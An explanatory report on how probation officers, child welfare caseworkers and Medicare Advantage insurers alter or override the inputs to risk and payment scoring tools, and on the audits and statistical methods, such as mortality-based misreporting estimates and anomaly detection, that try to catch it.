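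Officers changed the risk level for 27,480 people, or 10.6 percent, and about 99 percent of these changes were upward. Only 33 of these people had scored as high risk, but officers put 17,001 in the highest level. Yet 15.0 percent of the people whose level officers changed were arrested again within two years, compared with 18.9 percent of everyone in the study.

Cohen and colleagues used a statistic called the AUC to measure how well each set of levels predicted new arrests. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had a new arrest had a higher risk level than a randomly chosen person who did not, with a tie counting as half. Random guessing gives 0.5.

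| Reason for the override | People | AUC of original levels | AUC of officers' levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sex offense | 12,321 | 0.66 | 0.51 |
| Violence, mental illness or serious record as a youth | 1,931 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Officer's discretion | 13,228 | 0.67 | 0.63 |
| All overrides | 27,480 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

These figures cover only people whose level changed, so accuracy across the whole federal caseload presumably fell much less. Most of the lost accuracy came from people with sex offenses, whom federal policy let officers move up regardless of score. The original levels had separated these people fairly well, since 6.5 percent of those at low risk were arrested again, compared with 25.0 percent of those at moderate risk. Officers then put 93 percent of the whole group in the highest level, so the new levels barely separated them by risk.

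Officers might reply that the higher level brought closer supervision, which prevented new offenses. Cohen and colleagues reject this because the overall arrest rate was 15.0 percent under both sets of levels, but both sets describe the same people, so the rate could not have differed. *Examining Overrides of Risk Classifications for Offenders on Federal Supervision*, an earlier study of 58,524 people by Cohen, Pendergast and VanBenschoten, provides better evidence. In that study, people with overrides had new arrests about as often as others with the same original level. The simpler explanation is that the officers had not detected any extra risk. The alternative is that supervision canceled out almost exactly the amount they detected.

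A stronger defense is that officers care about how serious a new offense would be, while the AUC here is calculated from new arrests of any kind. An officer may reasonably watch someone closely because of a small chance that they will commit rape. But Cohen has also found that the tool predicts violent reoffending among people convicted of sex offenses, so it is at least somewhat useful for the more serious cases.

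More than half of the reasons officers wrote for discretionary overrides were factors the score already included, such as drug problems or criminal history, so officers were counting them twice. Some of the other reasons concerned workload. An officer might raise someone's level because electronic monitoring takes a lot of time, and anyone who later read that level as a prediction of crime would misunderstand it.

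Overrides can also lower a person's level, as 144 of 237 did in a Canadian study that Cohen and colleagues summarize, but the levels still became less accurate. Since the federal study, the courts have told officers to investigate a person's background thoroughly before assigning a supervision level, which may have reduced the automatic increases for sex offenses.

### How often do officers change the answers?

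The federal figures do not count changes to the answers on the form. An officer who exaggerates a person's drug problem there may get the risk level they want without an override, and the data would then show that the officer agreed with the tool.

Colorado Probation's *Probation and Parole Officers’ Compliance With Case Management Tools* summarizes a survey by Schaefer and Williamson (2018), who emailed 125 probation and parole staff in Australia and received 75 replies. About a third of those who replied said they completed assessments carelessly. A quarter said they had minimized, exaggerated or manipulated information. More than half had made decisions that were stricter or more lenient than the tool recommended.

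Careless officers may err in either direction, while manipulation moves the score toward the result an officer wants. Both seem related to working conditions. Emotionally exhausted staff were 2.5 times as likely to misuse the tools, and staff who felt they were accomplishing something had roughly half the odds of manipulating information. The survey can't show whether exhaustion caused the misuse, but it suggests that stricter rules alone may not prevent it.

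A quarter of the 75 who replied is only about 19 people. If none of the 50 who didn't reply had manipulated information, the true share would be about 15 percent, and if all of them had, it would be about 55 percent. Even if we knew the exact share of officers, we couldn't work out the share of false forms from it, because an officer who has done it once counts the same as one who does it every week.

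Riley's interviews don't show how many scores were affected either. They show only that at least one officer changed answers to test the result and that others applied the definitions differently. Virginia could look for a pattern in its own data. Among defendants whose other six answers add up to 4, a yes on drug abuse changes the recommendation to detention if the charge is a violent felony but not if it is a violent misdemeanor. If, among defendants with similar backgrounds, officers answered yes much more or less often in the felony cases than in the misdemeanor cases, they were probably taking the recommendation into account.

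### Very high risk and Probation Reset

Probation staff in England and Wales classify people as posing a low, medium, high or very high risk of serious harm. They start from a statistical prediction, then consider the person's circumstances and how soon an offense might happen. Under a rule dating from 2022, staff must complete a formal assessment before they set or change a level (HM Prison and Probation Service, *Risk of Serious Harm Guidance 2020*, 2020, March 2026 version).

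Earlier versions also told staff not to inflate risk out of anxiety or to get access to resources. The service removed that wording in January 2026 without giving a reason in its list of changes. In the formal assessment, staff must record their evidence and explain why they gave less weight to opposing evidence. This makes it harder to change a risk level casually, but someone determined to raise it can still exaggerate in a complete assessment.

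Practitioners had a new reason to raise risk ratings from April 2024, when the government introduced Probation Reset to relieve overworked staff. The policy stops routine supervision for most people in the last third of their sentence. By the end of 2025, it had stopped for 42,895 people, a quarter of everyone on probation in the community. Several groups are exempt, including anyone rated very high risk, so moving a person from high to very high keeps their routine supervision in place.

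*Probation Reset Implementation Evaluation* (Miller and Cullen, 2026), the official study of the Probation Reset policy, draws on 103 interviews with probation staff, judges, police, people on probation and others. Some practitioners disclosed that they had artificially raised the risk level of people they were worried about, to stop contact from ending. Others said they assessed risk as before, and some lacked the evidence to justify the top level. A senior officer said that the urge to raise levels had weakened in one office as staff got used to the policy.

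These admissions are good evidence because staff had little to gain by falsely confessing to government researchers. But Miller and Cullen do not report how many levels changed, and a rise in the national number of very-high-risk cases would not show how many either, since some people really do become more dangerous.

The practitioners' motives resemble those of doctors who exaggerate to get a patient treated. Many thought that people with unstable housing, addictions or mental health problems would do worse without regular meetings. But the top risk level means that a serious offense is more likely than not to happen imminently, so the police and other agencies must give the case top priority. A practitioner who rates someone at that level only to keep their weekly appointment may also subject them to much tighter restrictions and draw attention away from someone more dangerous.

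Other practitioners left the risk level alone and kept seeing people. An inspector said that some people with Reset on their file were getting "exactly the same service" as before. The policy's main success figure is a 75 percent fall in average recorded hours per person, but the calculation leaves out informal and unrecorded work, so actual hours may have fallen by less.

Miller and Cullen also found a possible case of bunching in Wales. Teams that took over Reset cases refused anyone who had completed less than half of their court-ordered rehabilitation days. Staff on those teams noticed that many people arrived with just enough days, and one suspected that some of the recorded days were not real rehabilitation activities. Practitioners may also have rushed to fit in real sessions before the transfer, which would produce the same pattern.

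### Local judgment or a call center

The best argument for letting officers depart from a score is that they know things the form leaves out. One officer asked Riley what to do with a homeless daily heroin user who had no job, friends or family and might die after release. Virginia's form predicts missed court dates and new arrests, not overdoses. Another described a first-time defendant charged with arson. The tool recommended release, and the officer agreed but wanted a release plan with local social services because so little was known about the person. Riley also cites research in which child welfare workers' overrides improved accuracy, so the poor federal results may not hold everywhere.

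Officers also use this freedom when no facts are missing. One told Riley that they did not recommend bond for people charged with child sex offenses because of "the optics of the charge," even though such defendants often had no criminal record. This protects the officer from criticism but may keep the defendant in jail. One agency found a less harmful way to avoid blame, by printing a disclaimer on every report that the recommendation came from a computer and was not the staff's opinion.

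Kentucky leaves less to local officers because staff in state-run call centers calculate the scores. They use the Public Safety Assessment, which Virginia is also adopting. Centralized scoring makes it easier to train and supervise staff, and two colleagues are less likely to use different definitions for years without noticing. In another state that uses the same assessment, the state agency told local offices to fill in the software however made most sense to them. A manager there called this "nuts" and warned that nobody would be able to compare the results.

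Central scoring also has drawbacks. It requires closer monitoring of staff and gives them less say, and the people calculating the score have never met the defendant. A mistake in a central definition affects the whole state, although it should be easier to find and correct than dozens of local ones. Central scoring can't correct a charge or arrest that was wrong to begin with. It also hasn't ended officers' influence in Kentucky, where the state's supreme court directs them to write reports on defendants' finances, past conduct and drug use. Riley found that these reports give officers considerable room to persuade a judge to depart from the score.

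Banning overrides would probably make matters worse. Cohen and colleagues warn that officers who can no longer disagree openly may manipulate the scores instead, and they recommend keeping overrides but using them sparingly. Because the federal system stores both the tool's risk level and the officer's, researchers can also check later which was right. They can't do that if the officer changed the employment answer instead.

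Virginia is combining parts of both approaches. Its new assessment gives separate scores for missed court dates and new arrests, with a flag for violence. The accompanying table recommends conditions of release but not whether to release someone, so officers will no longer have a reason to adjust an answer to turn "detain" into "release." Officers who feel strongly about a defendant will probably say so in the written report or tell the judge in person.

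## Caseworkers who adjust child welfare assessments

Some child welfare caseworkers have exaggerated foster children's problems to raise the pay of the children's caregivers. A pretrial officer who changes an answer on a risk form, by contrast, usually wants a different result for the defendant.

### One form, three uses

The Child and Adolescent Needs and Strengths assessment, or CANS, is a form on which a caseworker rates a child's problems and strengths. *Algorithmic Harms in Child Welfare* (Saxena and Guha, 2023) describes a version with 104 items that covers the child's behavior over the past 30 days. The form's designers intended it to help the people around a child discuss the child's needs and plan care, not to predict anything or set a price.

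In Wisconsin, caseworkers must complete the form within 30 days of a child entering care or moving to a new home, and every six months after that. Software then applies a scoring rule to the answers to recommend mental health services, choose a level of foster home (from 1 to 5, with better-trained foster parents at the higher levels) and calculate the foster parents' pay.

The Wisconsin Department of Children and Families (2026) lists a basic payment of $495 a month for a child aged 5 to 11, plus a supplement for greater needs. One supervisor told Saxena and Guha that some foster parents who had received $1,500 for an earlier child demanded the same for the next. At the 2026 basic rate, about $1,000 of that would have to come from extra payments. Other states also tie pay to CANS. Oregon has listed an extra $468 a month for a child with "intermediate" needs and $960 for one with "advanced"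 needs, so moving a child from intermediate to advanced adds almost $6,000 a year.

Because one set of answers serves all three purposes, a caseworker can't raise the foster parents' pay without also recording the child as sicker. If the caseworker records that the child has recovered, the foster parents who helped may have their pay cut. They will notice the cut at once, while an error in the mental health assessment may go unnoticed for months.

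Foster parents also supply much of the information. Caseworkers are supposed to interview teachers and others who know the child, but staff said high caseloads left time to interview only the foster parents, who benefit from a high score.

### What staff described

*A Framework of High-Stakes Algorithmic Decision-Making for the Public Sector* (Saxena, Badillo-Urquiola and colleagues, 2021) covers a private agency that provides child welfare services on the state's behalf to about 900 families and 1,300 children. Between August 2019 and March 2020, Saxena sat in on 55 meetings and interviewed 20 staff members. Saxena and Guha's later paper covers two years, 80 meetings and 20 interviews in the same child welfare system. The two papers share some interview material, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first.

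According to the staff, a caseworker enters the scores, the software produces a rate, and if the foster parents think the rate is too low, the caseworker raises the scores to increase it. In the first study, 18 of the 20 interviewees said that caseworkers manipulated the form for this purpose, and 17 knew CANS as the "rate-setting tool." Half said that new caseworkers learned the practice from colleagues and through experience. According to Saxena and Guha, experienced caseworkers taught new ones to produce higher payments "without raising any red flags."

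Caseworkers often adjusted assessments to keep a child from having to move. Good foster homes were scarce, and several foster parents had given notice because they couldn't afford to continue. Staff also thought the basic pay was too low. But some foster parents ran foster care "like a business," in Saxena and Guha's words, and routinely exaggerated children's behavior to get more money.

Caseworkers could raise the pay honestly by requesting an "exceptional" payment, which the Wisconsin Department of Children and Families offers for needs that the basic rate and the supplement don't cover. For example, it pays an extra $100 a month per child when siblings live together. A supervisor said that overworked staff were unlikely to think of requesting this payment until the night before the form was due. The request also needed a supervisor's approval, so changing the scores was easier.

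Some changes probably understated a child's needs. When CANS recommended a residential care center and none had room, staff altered the scores so that the child could go to a group home or foster home that wasn't equipped to care for them. The state therefore couldn't correct the records by subtracting a fixed amount from every score.

These studies are good evidence that the practice existed and of why it did, but they don't show how many forms were false. The 18 interviewees were describing what caseworkers did, not necessarily what they had done themselves, and only two of the 20 were frontline case managers. The agency's data specialists showed the researchers several cases in which pay kept rising, although the state had expected good care to lower it over time. Saxena and Guha attribute this to manipulation, but nobody examined the children to find out whether some had also become more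 troubled.

### Gaming or repair

Saxena and Guha call the practice "gamification," but they think "repair work" describes it better, because caseworkers were putting in extra effort to make a poor tool serve families. A program director at the agency said, "I don't think we are gaming the algorithm." The director saw CANS as a policy like any other, and thought caseworkers had always bent policies to make them work for people. Eight of the 20 interviewees in the first study did not consider the resulting decisions unethical.

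The best example of repair involves a child who has a severe mental health episode every year around the holidays. One of the foster parents then has to quit work to provide full-time care. The form covers only the previous 30 days, so an assessment in the fall shows the child doing well. A consultant at the agency said that staff "edit scores in anticipation for these upcoming needs."

The caseworker has misreported the child's symptoms to correct the payment, recording episodes that did not occur in the period the form covers. The family may well deserve the money, and a long-term description of the child would mention those episodes. "Gaming" is a better word when a foster parent insists on the previous child's rate and the caseworker finds symptoms to justify it. Someone who reads the two forms later cannot tell these cases apart.

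Exaggerated scores can also harm the children. Twelve of the 20 interviewees said that such scores led to unnecessary services. A case manager described a child sent to therapy because of a foster parent's exaggerations. When asked in therapy why they were so sad, the child answered, "I'm not sad." Saxena and colleagues add that such children keep hearing that something is wrong with them, and an underfunded agency has to pay for the sessions.

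The agency also compared successive scores to judge whether a child was improving, and the results affected where children lived. A clinical therapist objected that behavior often gets worse when therapy starts, because the child is finally dealing with what happened. When foster parents' pay also depends on the form, a rising score could mean that the child is getting worse, that therapy has begun to work, or that the foster parents have asked for more money. Correcting a false score would look like a sudden recovery and cut the family's income, so the next caseworker has a reason to leave it unchanged.

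The agency had a second tool, called 7ei, which did not set anyone's pay. Teams used it to discuss a child's trauma and support and to score seven areas. Managers refused to combine the scores into one number because they believed staff were more likely to manipulate a single figure. Neither study reports tampering with 7ei. That may be because no money depended on it, but teams also filled it in together and had much more training.

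### Washington's form and the caseworkers' notes

*How to Train a (Bad) Algorithmic Caseworker* (Saxena, Repaci and colleagues, 2022) compared caseworkers' risk ratings with their notes on the same cases, which nobody did for the Wisconsin forms. The ratings came from the Washington Assessment of Risk Model (WARM), on which caseworkers investigating possible abuse or neglect rate risks from 0 to 5. The paper used data on 2,000 cases in Washington State, for which earlier researchers had converted the risks described in the notes into numbers.

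Saxena, Repaci and colleagues looked for clear contradictions between the form and the notes on items that both covered. In the table, the first percentage is the share of cases with a risk in the notes where the form recorded "no risk." The second is the share of cases with no risk in the notes where the form recorded at least a moderate risk. A dash means they reported no figure.

| Item | Risk in notes, none on form | Risk on form, none in notes |
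|---|---|---|
| Unsafe home | 31.5% | 2.7% |
| Economic hardship | 27.2% | – |
| Medical evidence of sexual abuse | 25.0% | – |
| Lack of basic resources | 22.6% | 3.7% |
| Child's poor emotional condition | 17.8% | 8.4% |
| Child's difficult behavior | 13.2% | 7.7% |
| Child unable to protect themselves | 2.3% | 45.4% |

On most items, the form was more likely to omit a risk that the notes described than to add one. These percentages are not error rates, because the same caseworker wrote both records and nobody checked either against the family's actual situation. The two records can also differ when both are right. For example, if a caseworker finds that a child was sexually abused but that the mother has since thrown the abuser out, the form may show a high risk because the abuse happened, while the notes say there is no continuing danger.

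There are other innocent explanations. The form may not have had a suitable place for what the caseworker saw, the risk may have changed during the investigation, or the caseworker may have written the notes later and remembered the case differently. The researchers who turned the notes into numbers could also have misread some of them.

Workload might explain some of the "no risk" entries. Cases with low overall ratings got a lighter investigation that did not require anyone to meet the child or caregiver in person. This gave overworked caseworkers a reason to rate risks low, but the comparison can't show whether any of them did so for that reason.

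A form can also mislead when the caseworker believes every answer on it. The caseworker's opinion of how well the parent cooperated with the agency was among the best predictors of a high overall risk rating. Each extra point of concern about cooperation raised the odds of a high rating by about 52 percent. The caseworker supplies both ratings, so a parent who argues with the caseworker may be rated a higher risk than an equally dangerous parent who is polite.

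*Beyond Predictive Algorithms in Child Welfare* (Moon, Saxena and colleagues, 2024) gives reasons for caution about treating caseworkers' notes as more truthful than risk forms, even though the notes contain more detail. The researchers tested whether forms or notes from a Midwestern agency could predict which children would not return to their parents. The best model using only forms identified 16.7 percent of these cases, and the best model using only notes identified 35.7 percent. Picking one case in five at random would have found 20 percent of them.

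This doesn't prove that either record was false. Courts decide whether a child goes home, and they consider more than the facts in a caseworker's file. The best form-based model also used a questionnaire that parents fill in. Moon and colleagues point out that notes present the writer's perspective, so a caseworker who misjudged a family would probably do so in both the notes and the form. A mismatch is a good reason to review a case, as auditors do in other fields, but someone would still need to visit the home or talk to the child's teacher to find out which record is right.

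### Scores from linked records

Some agencies use tools that take most of their data from existing records instead of from staff answers. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who take reports of suspected abuse have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool since 2016. It uses hundreds of facts from linked government records to score, from 1 to 20, the risk that the child will enter foster care within two years. A call screener recommends whether to investigate, and a supervisor decides. If the score is 18 or higher, the supervisor can refuse an investigation only by overriding the tool and explaining why.

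For *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022), Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues spent about 37 hours observing and interviewing nine screeners and four supervisors there. The staff could not change the inputs much without making their own documentation incomplete or inaccurate, but they had found a few ways to experiment. A screener might leave a relative out, run the score, then put the relative back and run it again. The pretrial officer also tried out different answers, but the screeners did so mainly to learn how the tool worked.

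The county had told its staff little about the model, to discourage them from gaming it. They responded by betting on scores and comparing results. Their guesses were often good, but some were wrong. For example, they believed that listing more people always raised the score, but listing more children lowered it.

Staff could influence the score somewhat through the type of allegation they recorded, which the county added to the model in 2018 because it wanted the score to reflect what callers reported. One participant avoided going "super crazy on allegations" when doing so seemed likely to raise the score unfairly. This would be selective omission if the allegations left out were true, but it might make the record more accurate if they were doubtful. Kawakami and colleagues don't say which the participant did or how often this happened.

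People outside the agency can change the data too. Screeners described parents in custody disputes who repeatedly reported each other. Earlier reports raise the score, so a family can get a high score because two adults are fighting. The linked records would be correct, since the calls did take place.

Staff in Allegheny County faced pressure mostly over their screening decisions rather than the data fed into the tool. Managers held monthly meetings about how often staff overrode the tool, and some staff said they went along with scores they disagreed with to avoid criticism. One screener had decided against an investigation but recommended one after seeing a high score, even though the score was below the level that required an investigation.

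Staff in Douglas County, Colorado, could disagree with a risk score more easily. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) analyzed transcripts of 41 meetings where teams discussed 207 reports of suspected maltreatment. A model calculated each score from 460 facts about past child welfare cases and public benefits, and the county randomly chose which teams could see the scores. Those teams discussed each report before looking at its score.

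Eiermann and colleagues describe no case in which staff altered an input. Staff had little opportunity to do so, because the model did not use the current report and the team had already reached an initial decision before seeing the score. When a score surprised them, they usually kept their decision and explained why the tool must have missed something. One team declined to investigate a report with a score of 19 because the family's earlier problems "are from the past." Only two decisions changed because of a high score.

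The recordings come from one county soon after it introduced the tool. The teams knew that researchers were watching, and a caseworker would be unlikely to falsify a record on camera. But the staff also had no obvious reason to falsify records, because they could ignore the score.

Linked data may not be the only reason these counties had less manipulation than the Wisconsin agency. In Wisconsin, the score set a family's income, and staff didn't have time to use the official way around it. If Douglas County's scores had decided what foster parents earned, its caseworkers might have looked harder for something to change.

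When caseworkers no longer supply the answers that a tool scores, they also cannot make honest corrections. In one Allegheny County case, the score seemed to be high mainly because the tool had counted the child's father. The screener knew that he was in jail and had no contact with the child, but the tool did not account for that, so staff had to override the score.

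## Which audits find which changes

Nobody examined the foster children in Wisconsin to check whether their caseworkers had scored them correctly. Medicare checks the diagnoses that private insurers report against patients' charts, but it doesn't examine the patients.

### What a chart audit accepts

CMS calls these chart audits risk adjustment data validation, and they are its main tool for identifying overpayments to insurers. Each audit covers one of an insurer's contracts with Medicare. According to CMS, its staff identify the members an audit could cover, draw a sample of them, and ask the insurer for records of their face-to-face visits. Samples run from 35 to 200 members, according to *RADV Audits in 2026* (2026), a guide from RAAPID, a company that sells to insurers. Reviewers then check whether the records support the diagnoses that raised the payment. If the records don't, CMS treats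 the extra payment as an overpayment.

"Support" means that the chart backs up the code, not that the patient has the disease. If Mr. Smith's doctor wrongly confirmed morbid obesity at a body mass index of 33, the diagnosis can pass because the doctor's statement is enough. If his index had instead been 38 for years, and his insurer added the code from the nurse's measurements without a doctor's diagnosis, the audit should reject the code even though he qualifies for it.

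A stricter auditor can ask whether the test results fit the diagnosis, as the obstetrician did when reviewing anemia codes for a Blue Cross insurer. That would catch the false obesity diagnosis, but not a false measurement or an accurate one that someone produced on purpose, like the raised clotting value of a liver patient on blood thinners.

The audits matter financially because of extrapolation, which applies the sample's error rate to the whole contract. Groom Law Group's *Court Rules That CMS Cannot Extrapolate Medicare Advantage Risk Adjustment Audit Results* (2025) gives the example of a $1 billion contract in which 5 percent of the sampled conditions fail and CMS recovers $50 million. (This is simplified, because part of each payment depends on age and sex, not diagnosis.) Without extrapolation, CMS recovers only what it paid for the failed diagnoses in the sample. If the sample had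 200 members with three paying conditions each, 5 percent would be 30 diagnoses, worth about $100,000 at MedPAC's average of $3,400 each.

Extrapolating from a small sample is risky. If 10 percent of a contract's diagnoses lack support, a random sample of 35 will usually have a failure rate between 0 and 20 percent. A sample of 200 will usually have a rate between 6 and 14 percent, which is still a wide range when the contract is worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

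### From 60 contracts to 550

CMS used to audit about 60 contracts for each payment year and fell years behind. In May 2025 it announced that it would audit every eligible contract, about 550 a year, and planned to hire 2,000 coders to clear the backlog, according to RISE's *CMS update*.

Four months later, the federal court in Texas struck down the 2023 rule behind the audits. The Health Lawyer's *Medicare Advantage Under Continued Scrutiny* (2026) explains that CMS had proposed dropping the allowance for looser documentation in traditional Medicare for one set of reasons, then dropped it for different reasons that the public had no chance to comment on. The same rule authorized extrapolation from payment year 2018 onward, so CMS lost that authority too. CMS filed its appeal brief in March 2026. America's Health Insurance Plans (2026), the insurers' association, argued in response in its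 own brief that leaving out the allowance defies sound actuarial practice.

CMS says it will obey the ruling while it stands, so the audits continue but the extrapolated penalties are on hold. CMS (2026) notified insurers of the audits for payment year 2020 on March 20 and for 2021 on May 29. The last scheduled audits, for 2025, should begin in April 2027. The payments for 2020 depended on diagnoses from 2019, so reviewers are reading notes on visits from seven years ago. They can't check a weight recorded in 2019 by weighing the patient now.

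On November 16, 2026, CMS proposed new audit rules, with comments due by January 19, 2027. CMS estimates that the rules would let it collect an average of about $9 billion in overpayments per payment year, according to EconoTimes' *CMS Adds Medicare Advantage Audit Changes to Sweeping Healthcare Proposal* (2026). MedPAC puts the cost of extra coding in 2026 at $22 billion, even after the 5.9 percent cut. The two estimates cover different years, but the gap suggests that charts support much of the extra coding. Many of the added diagnoses may be true, or doctors may be documenting false ones properly.

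The health department's inspector general runs separate audits. Pifer Parduhn (2026), in *Federal watchdog accuses Humana, UnitedHealthcare Medicare Advantage plans of upcoding*, reports that one Humana plan and one UnitedHealthcare plan were overpaid almost $180 million in total over two years. That figure doesn't show what share of the plans' diagnoses failed the audits.

### The insurer with the highest rate

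Auditors with limited staff have to decide which insurers to examine first. The insurer that reports the most illness may not be the best place to start, because it may simply have the sickest members.

Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues (2024), in *Who's Gaming the System?*, model an insurer that weighs the payout from reporting more illness against the cost of exaggerating, such as the work of producing evidence or the risk of a penalty. Call the true share of members with a diagnosis *t* and the reported share *r*. Each insurer has its own deterrence parameter, λ, which is high if the insurer is reluctant to exaggerate. In the paper's example, the payout equals *r* and the cost grows with the square of the exaggeration:

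net gain = r − λ × (r − t)²

The insurer keeps raising *r* until a little more exaggeration would cost as much as it brings in. That happens at

r = t + 1 ÷ (2λ)

Suppose 5 percent of insurer A's members have the disease, and A faces a deterrence of 10. It adds 1/20, or 5 percentage points, and reports 10 percent. At insurer B, 12 percent of members have the disease, and the deterrence is 30. B adds only 1/60, or 1.7 points, and reports 13.7 percent. An auditor who went by the reported rates would visit B first, although A exaggerates three times as much.

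The auditor can't work out A's deterrence from its reported rate alone. A reported rate of 10 percent fits a true rate of 5 percent with a deterrence of 10, or a true rate of 9 percent with a deterrence of 50. Chang and colleagues prove that an auditor who doesn't know the true rate can find only a lower limit for the deterrence. That limit is 5 for A and about 3.7 for B, so ranking the insurers by it puts them in the wrong order.

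The solution is to compare what the two insurers would report for the same patients. An analyst trains a model on patients' characteristics, their insurer and whether they received the diagnosis. The model then predicts each patient's chance of receiving it from A and from B. If the predictions are accurate, the results look like this:

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Reported for its own members | 10.0% | 13.7% |
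| Reported for A's members | 10.0% | 6.7% |
| Reported for B's members | 17.0% | 13.7% |

A reports more illness than B in each group of patients, so the ranking is now correct. The ranking still doesn't show how many of A's diagnoses are false.

In simulations, the researchers set how strongly each of 20 insurers was deterred from exaggerating. When the insurers' members differed a lot in health, the best version of this method put an average of 86 percent of the five worst offenders among its first seven choices, compared with 52 percent for a standard anomaly detector. Ranking by reported rates did worse than choosing at random when the insurers most inclined to exaggerate had the healthiest members. When all the insurers had similar members, the new method had no advantage over the anomaly detector.

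The test on real data is much weaker. Chang and colleagues did not have private insurers' claims, so they used 37,893 patients to rank US states by how readily doctors in traditional Medicare diagnosed uncomplicated diabetes. States that ranked as more prone to gaming tended to have more for-profit providers. But the researchers compared the ranking with 104 state statistics, and only one of the five strongest positive correlations they list was statistically significant. With that many comparisons, about five should reach significance by chance. Doctors in traditional Medicare also have little to gain from an extra diabetes code.

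A more basic limitation is that the method treats every unexplained difference between insurers as gaming. An insurer would rank among the worst if it found true diagnoses that other insurers miss, or if its members were sicker in ways the data don't show. If all insurers exaggerate equally, none stands out. The ranking is therefore a reasonable way to choose whom to audit, but not evidence against the insurer at the top. The researchers suggest running the method alongside existing audits at first, without acting on the results.

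### Deaths that should have followed

Zapzalka, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Misreporting in the Presence of Genuine Modification*, try to measure false diagnoses directly. A false diagnosis code doesn't have the consequences of the disease itself, such as a higher risk of death. If an insurer's patients with a deadly diagnosis die less often than expected, some of them may not have the disease.

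The misreporting rate is the share of reported cases in which the patient does not have the condition. The method estimates it from three numbers:

- The expected effect is how much the disease should raise the risk of death among the members reported to have it. Analysts estimate it from similar patients in traditional Medicare, where the researchers assume nobody has a reason to misreport.
- The observed effect is how much more often the reported members die than similar members of the same insurer without the diagnosis.
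- The effect among the unreported is how much the disease would raise the risk of death among members without the diagnosis, if they had it.

Each true case adds its full effect to the observed figure, and each false case adds nothing. The people with false diagnoses are really people without the disease, so the method assumes that the disease would have affected them as it would affect the unreported. The observed effect therefore falls short of the expected effect by the misreporting rate times the effect among the unreported. Rearranging gives

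misreporting rate = (expected effect − observed effect) ÷ effect among the unreported

Suppose an insurer reports the disease in 1,000 members. The disease should raise their risk of death by 20 percentage points, causing 200 extra deaths. The observed increase is only 15 points, or 150 extra deaths, so 50 expected deaths are missing. If the effect among the unreported is also 20 points, each false diagnosis accounts for 0.20 of a missing death. The 50 missing deaths then imply 250 false diagnoses, a misreporting rate of 25 percent.

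The third number matters because people without the disease may be younger or stronger. If the disease would raise their risk by only 0.10, it would take 500 false diagnoses to explain the same 50 missing deaths.

This approach distinguishes real changes in disease from misreporting better than a comparison of diagnosis rates does. If an insurer prevents the disease in half the members who would have developed it, the number of diagnoses falls, but those who still get it should die at the expected rate. The estimate of misreporting then stays the same.

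Estimating misreporting from a diagnosis's effect on the risk of death works poorly for diseases that rarely kill. If the effect among the unreported is 0.20, an error of 0.01 in the observed effect changes the estimated misreporting rate by 5 percentage points. If that effect is 0.02, the same error changes the estimate by 50 points. Zapzalka and colleagues therefore used only diagnoses that affected at least 1 percent of the people they studied and raised the risk of death by more than 0.10.

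They applied the method to people who moved from traditional Medicare to a private insurer. Doctors in traditional Medicare had recorded these people's earlier illnesses, so the private insurer could not have altered the data used to find similar patients. As a check, they included two diagnoses that did not affect payment, so insurers had no financial reason to invent them. The estimated misreporting rates for these were statistically indistinguishable from zero. The rates were well above zero for two diagnoses that did affect payment, malnutrition and a group of severe cancers.

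In separate estimates for five insurers, the rate for the cancer group was significantly above zero at two. This doesn't rule out a rate above zero at the other three, because estimates for a single insurer are less precise.

### Mild cases

The main weakness of this method is that it can count true but mild cases as false. Suppose that all 1,000 members in the earlier example, where the expected effect was 0.20, have the disease. Doctors found 500 cases in the usual way, and these raise the risk of death by 0.20. The insurer found the other 500 through screening, early enough that they raise it by only 0.10. The average effect is 0.15, so the formula gives a misreporting rate of 25 percent even though every diagnosis is correct.

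Zapzalka and colleagues rule this out by assuming that a disease has the same effect on similar patients whoever insures them. That assumption is doubtful for Medicare Advantage, where insurers look for illness through health risk assessments and chart reviews. Malnutrition ranges from mild to life-threatening, and patients with the same type of cancer may have months or years to live. The researchers also counted deaths in the year of the diagnosis, and patients diagnosed at a screening visit must have lived long enough to attend it.

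The two diagnoses that don't pay help rule out some other explanations. If people who switch to private insurers were hardier than those who stay, they should also have survived the nonpaying conditions unusually well. But the results are consistent with insurers either inventing paying diagnoses or searching hard for mild cases of them, since insurers have little reason to screen for conditions that don't pay.

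Better care could have a similar effect, because if a private insurer treats the disease more successfully, fewer patients die and the method counts the survivors as evidence of misreporting. The comparison data are also flawed, because traditional Medicare's records leave out many true diagnoses. If doctors there mostly omit mild cases, the recorded cases will make the disease look deadlier than it is. Chang and colleagues searched traditional Medicare for gaming, but the later paper, by most of the same researchers, uses it as a baseline assumed to be free of gaming.

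An auditor could test the mild-case explanation by comparing severity. For malnutrition, the auditor would compare weight loss and muscle strength in a random sample of patients from both branches of Medicare. If the private insurer's patients had lost less weight but still met the clinical definition, screening would explain the missing deaths. If many had lost no weight, the misreporting estimate would be much more convincing.

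### False entries that look ordinary

Anomaly detection searches for records or institutions that look unlike the rest, and it needs neither honest comparison data nor a list of known frauds. In *Can Machine Learning Target Health Care Fraud?*, Shekhar, Leder-Luis and Akoglu applied it to 7.3 million Medicare hospital stays at 2,207 hospitals in 2017. They combined three rankings, based on unusual combinations of diagnosis and procedure codes, differences between each hospital's billing groups and those of similar hospitals, and spending that patients' characteristics and medical histories did not explain.

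Of the 50 most suspicious hospitals, 21 had appeared in Department of Justice press releases about fraud, compared with 1 in 12 hospitals nationally. The codes that made hospitals look suspicious tended to be well paid and ambiguous, rather than codes for rare conditions that are expensive to treat. These results are encouraging, but the press releases cover all years and several kinds of fraud, including kickbacks for referring patients. If investigators also choose targets by unusual spending, that would explain part of the overlap between the two lists.

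An audit that looks for outliers relies on the assumption that most hospitals behave honestly and the dishonest ones stand out. It will miss a practice that has become normal. It can also miss false entries that resemble true ones, as many will. Suppose an insurer's software searches for members who take insulin but have no recorded diabetes complications, and a doctor then diagnoses complications in all of them. Some of the diagnoses may be false, but every member who received one looks like a typical patient with complications.

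Zapzalka and colleagues tested such a detector in a simulated loan program where some applicants falsely reported having a job. They varied the share of false reports from 0 to 20 percent, but the detector's estimate hardly changed. The applicants who lied had plausible ages, education and family circumstances for someone with a job, so their forms looked ordinary. The method based on consequences recovered the true share, though the data were simulated to meet its assumptions.

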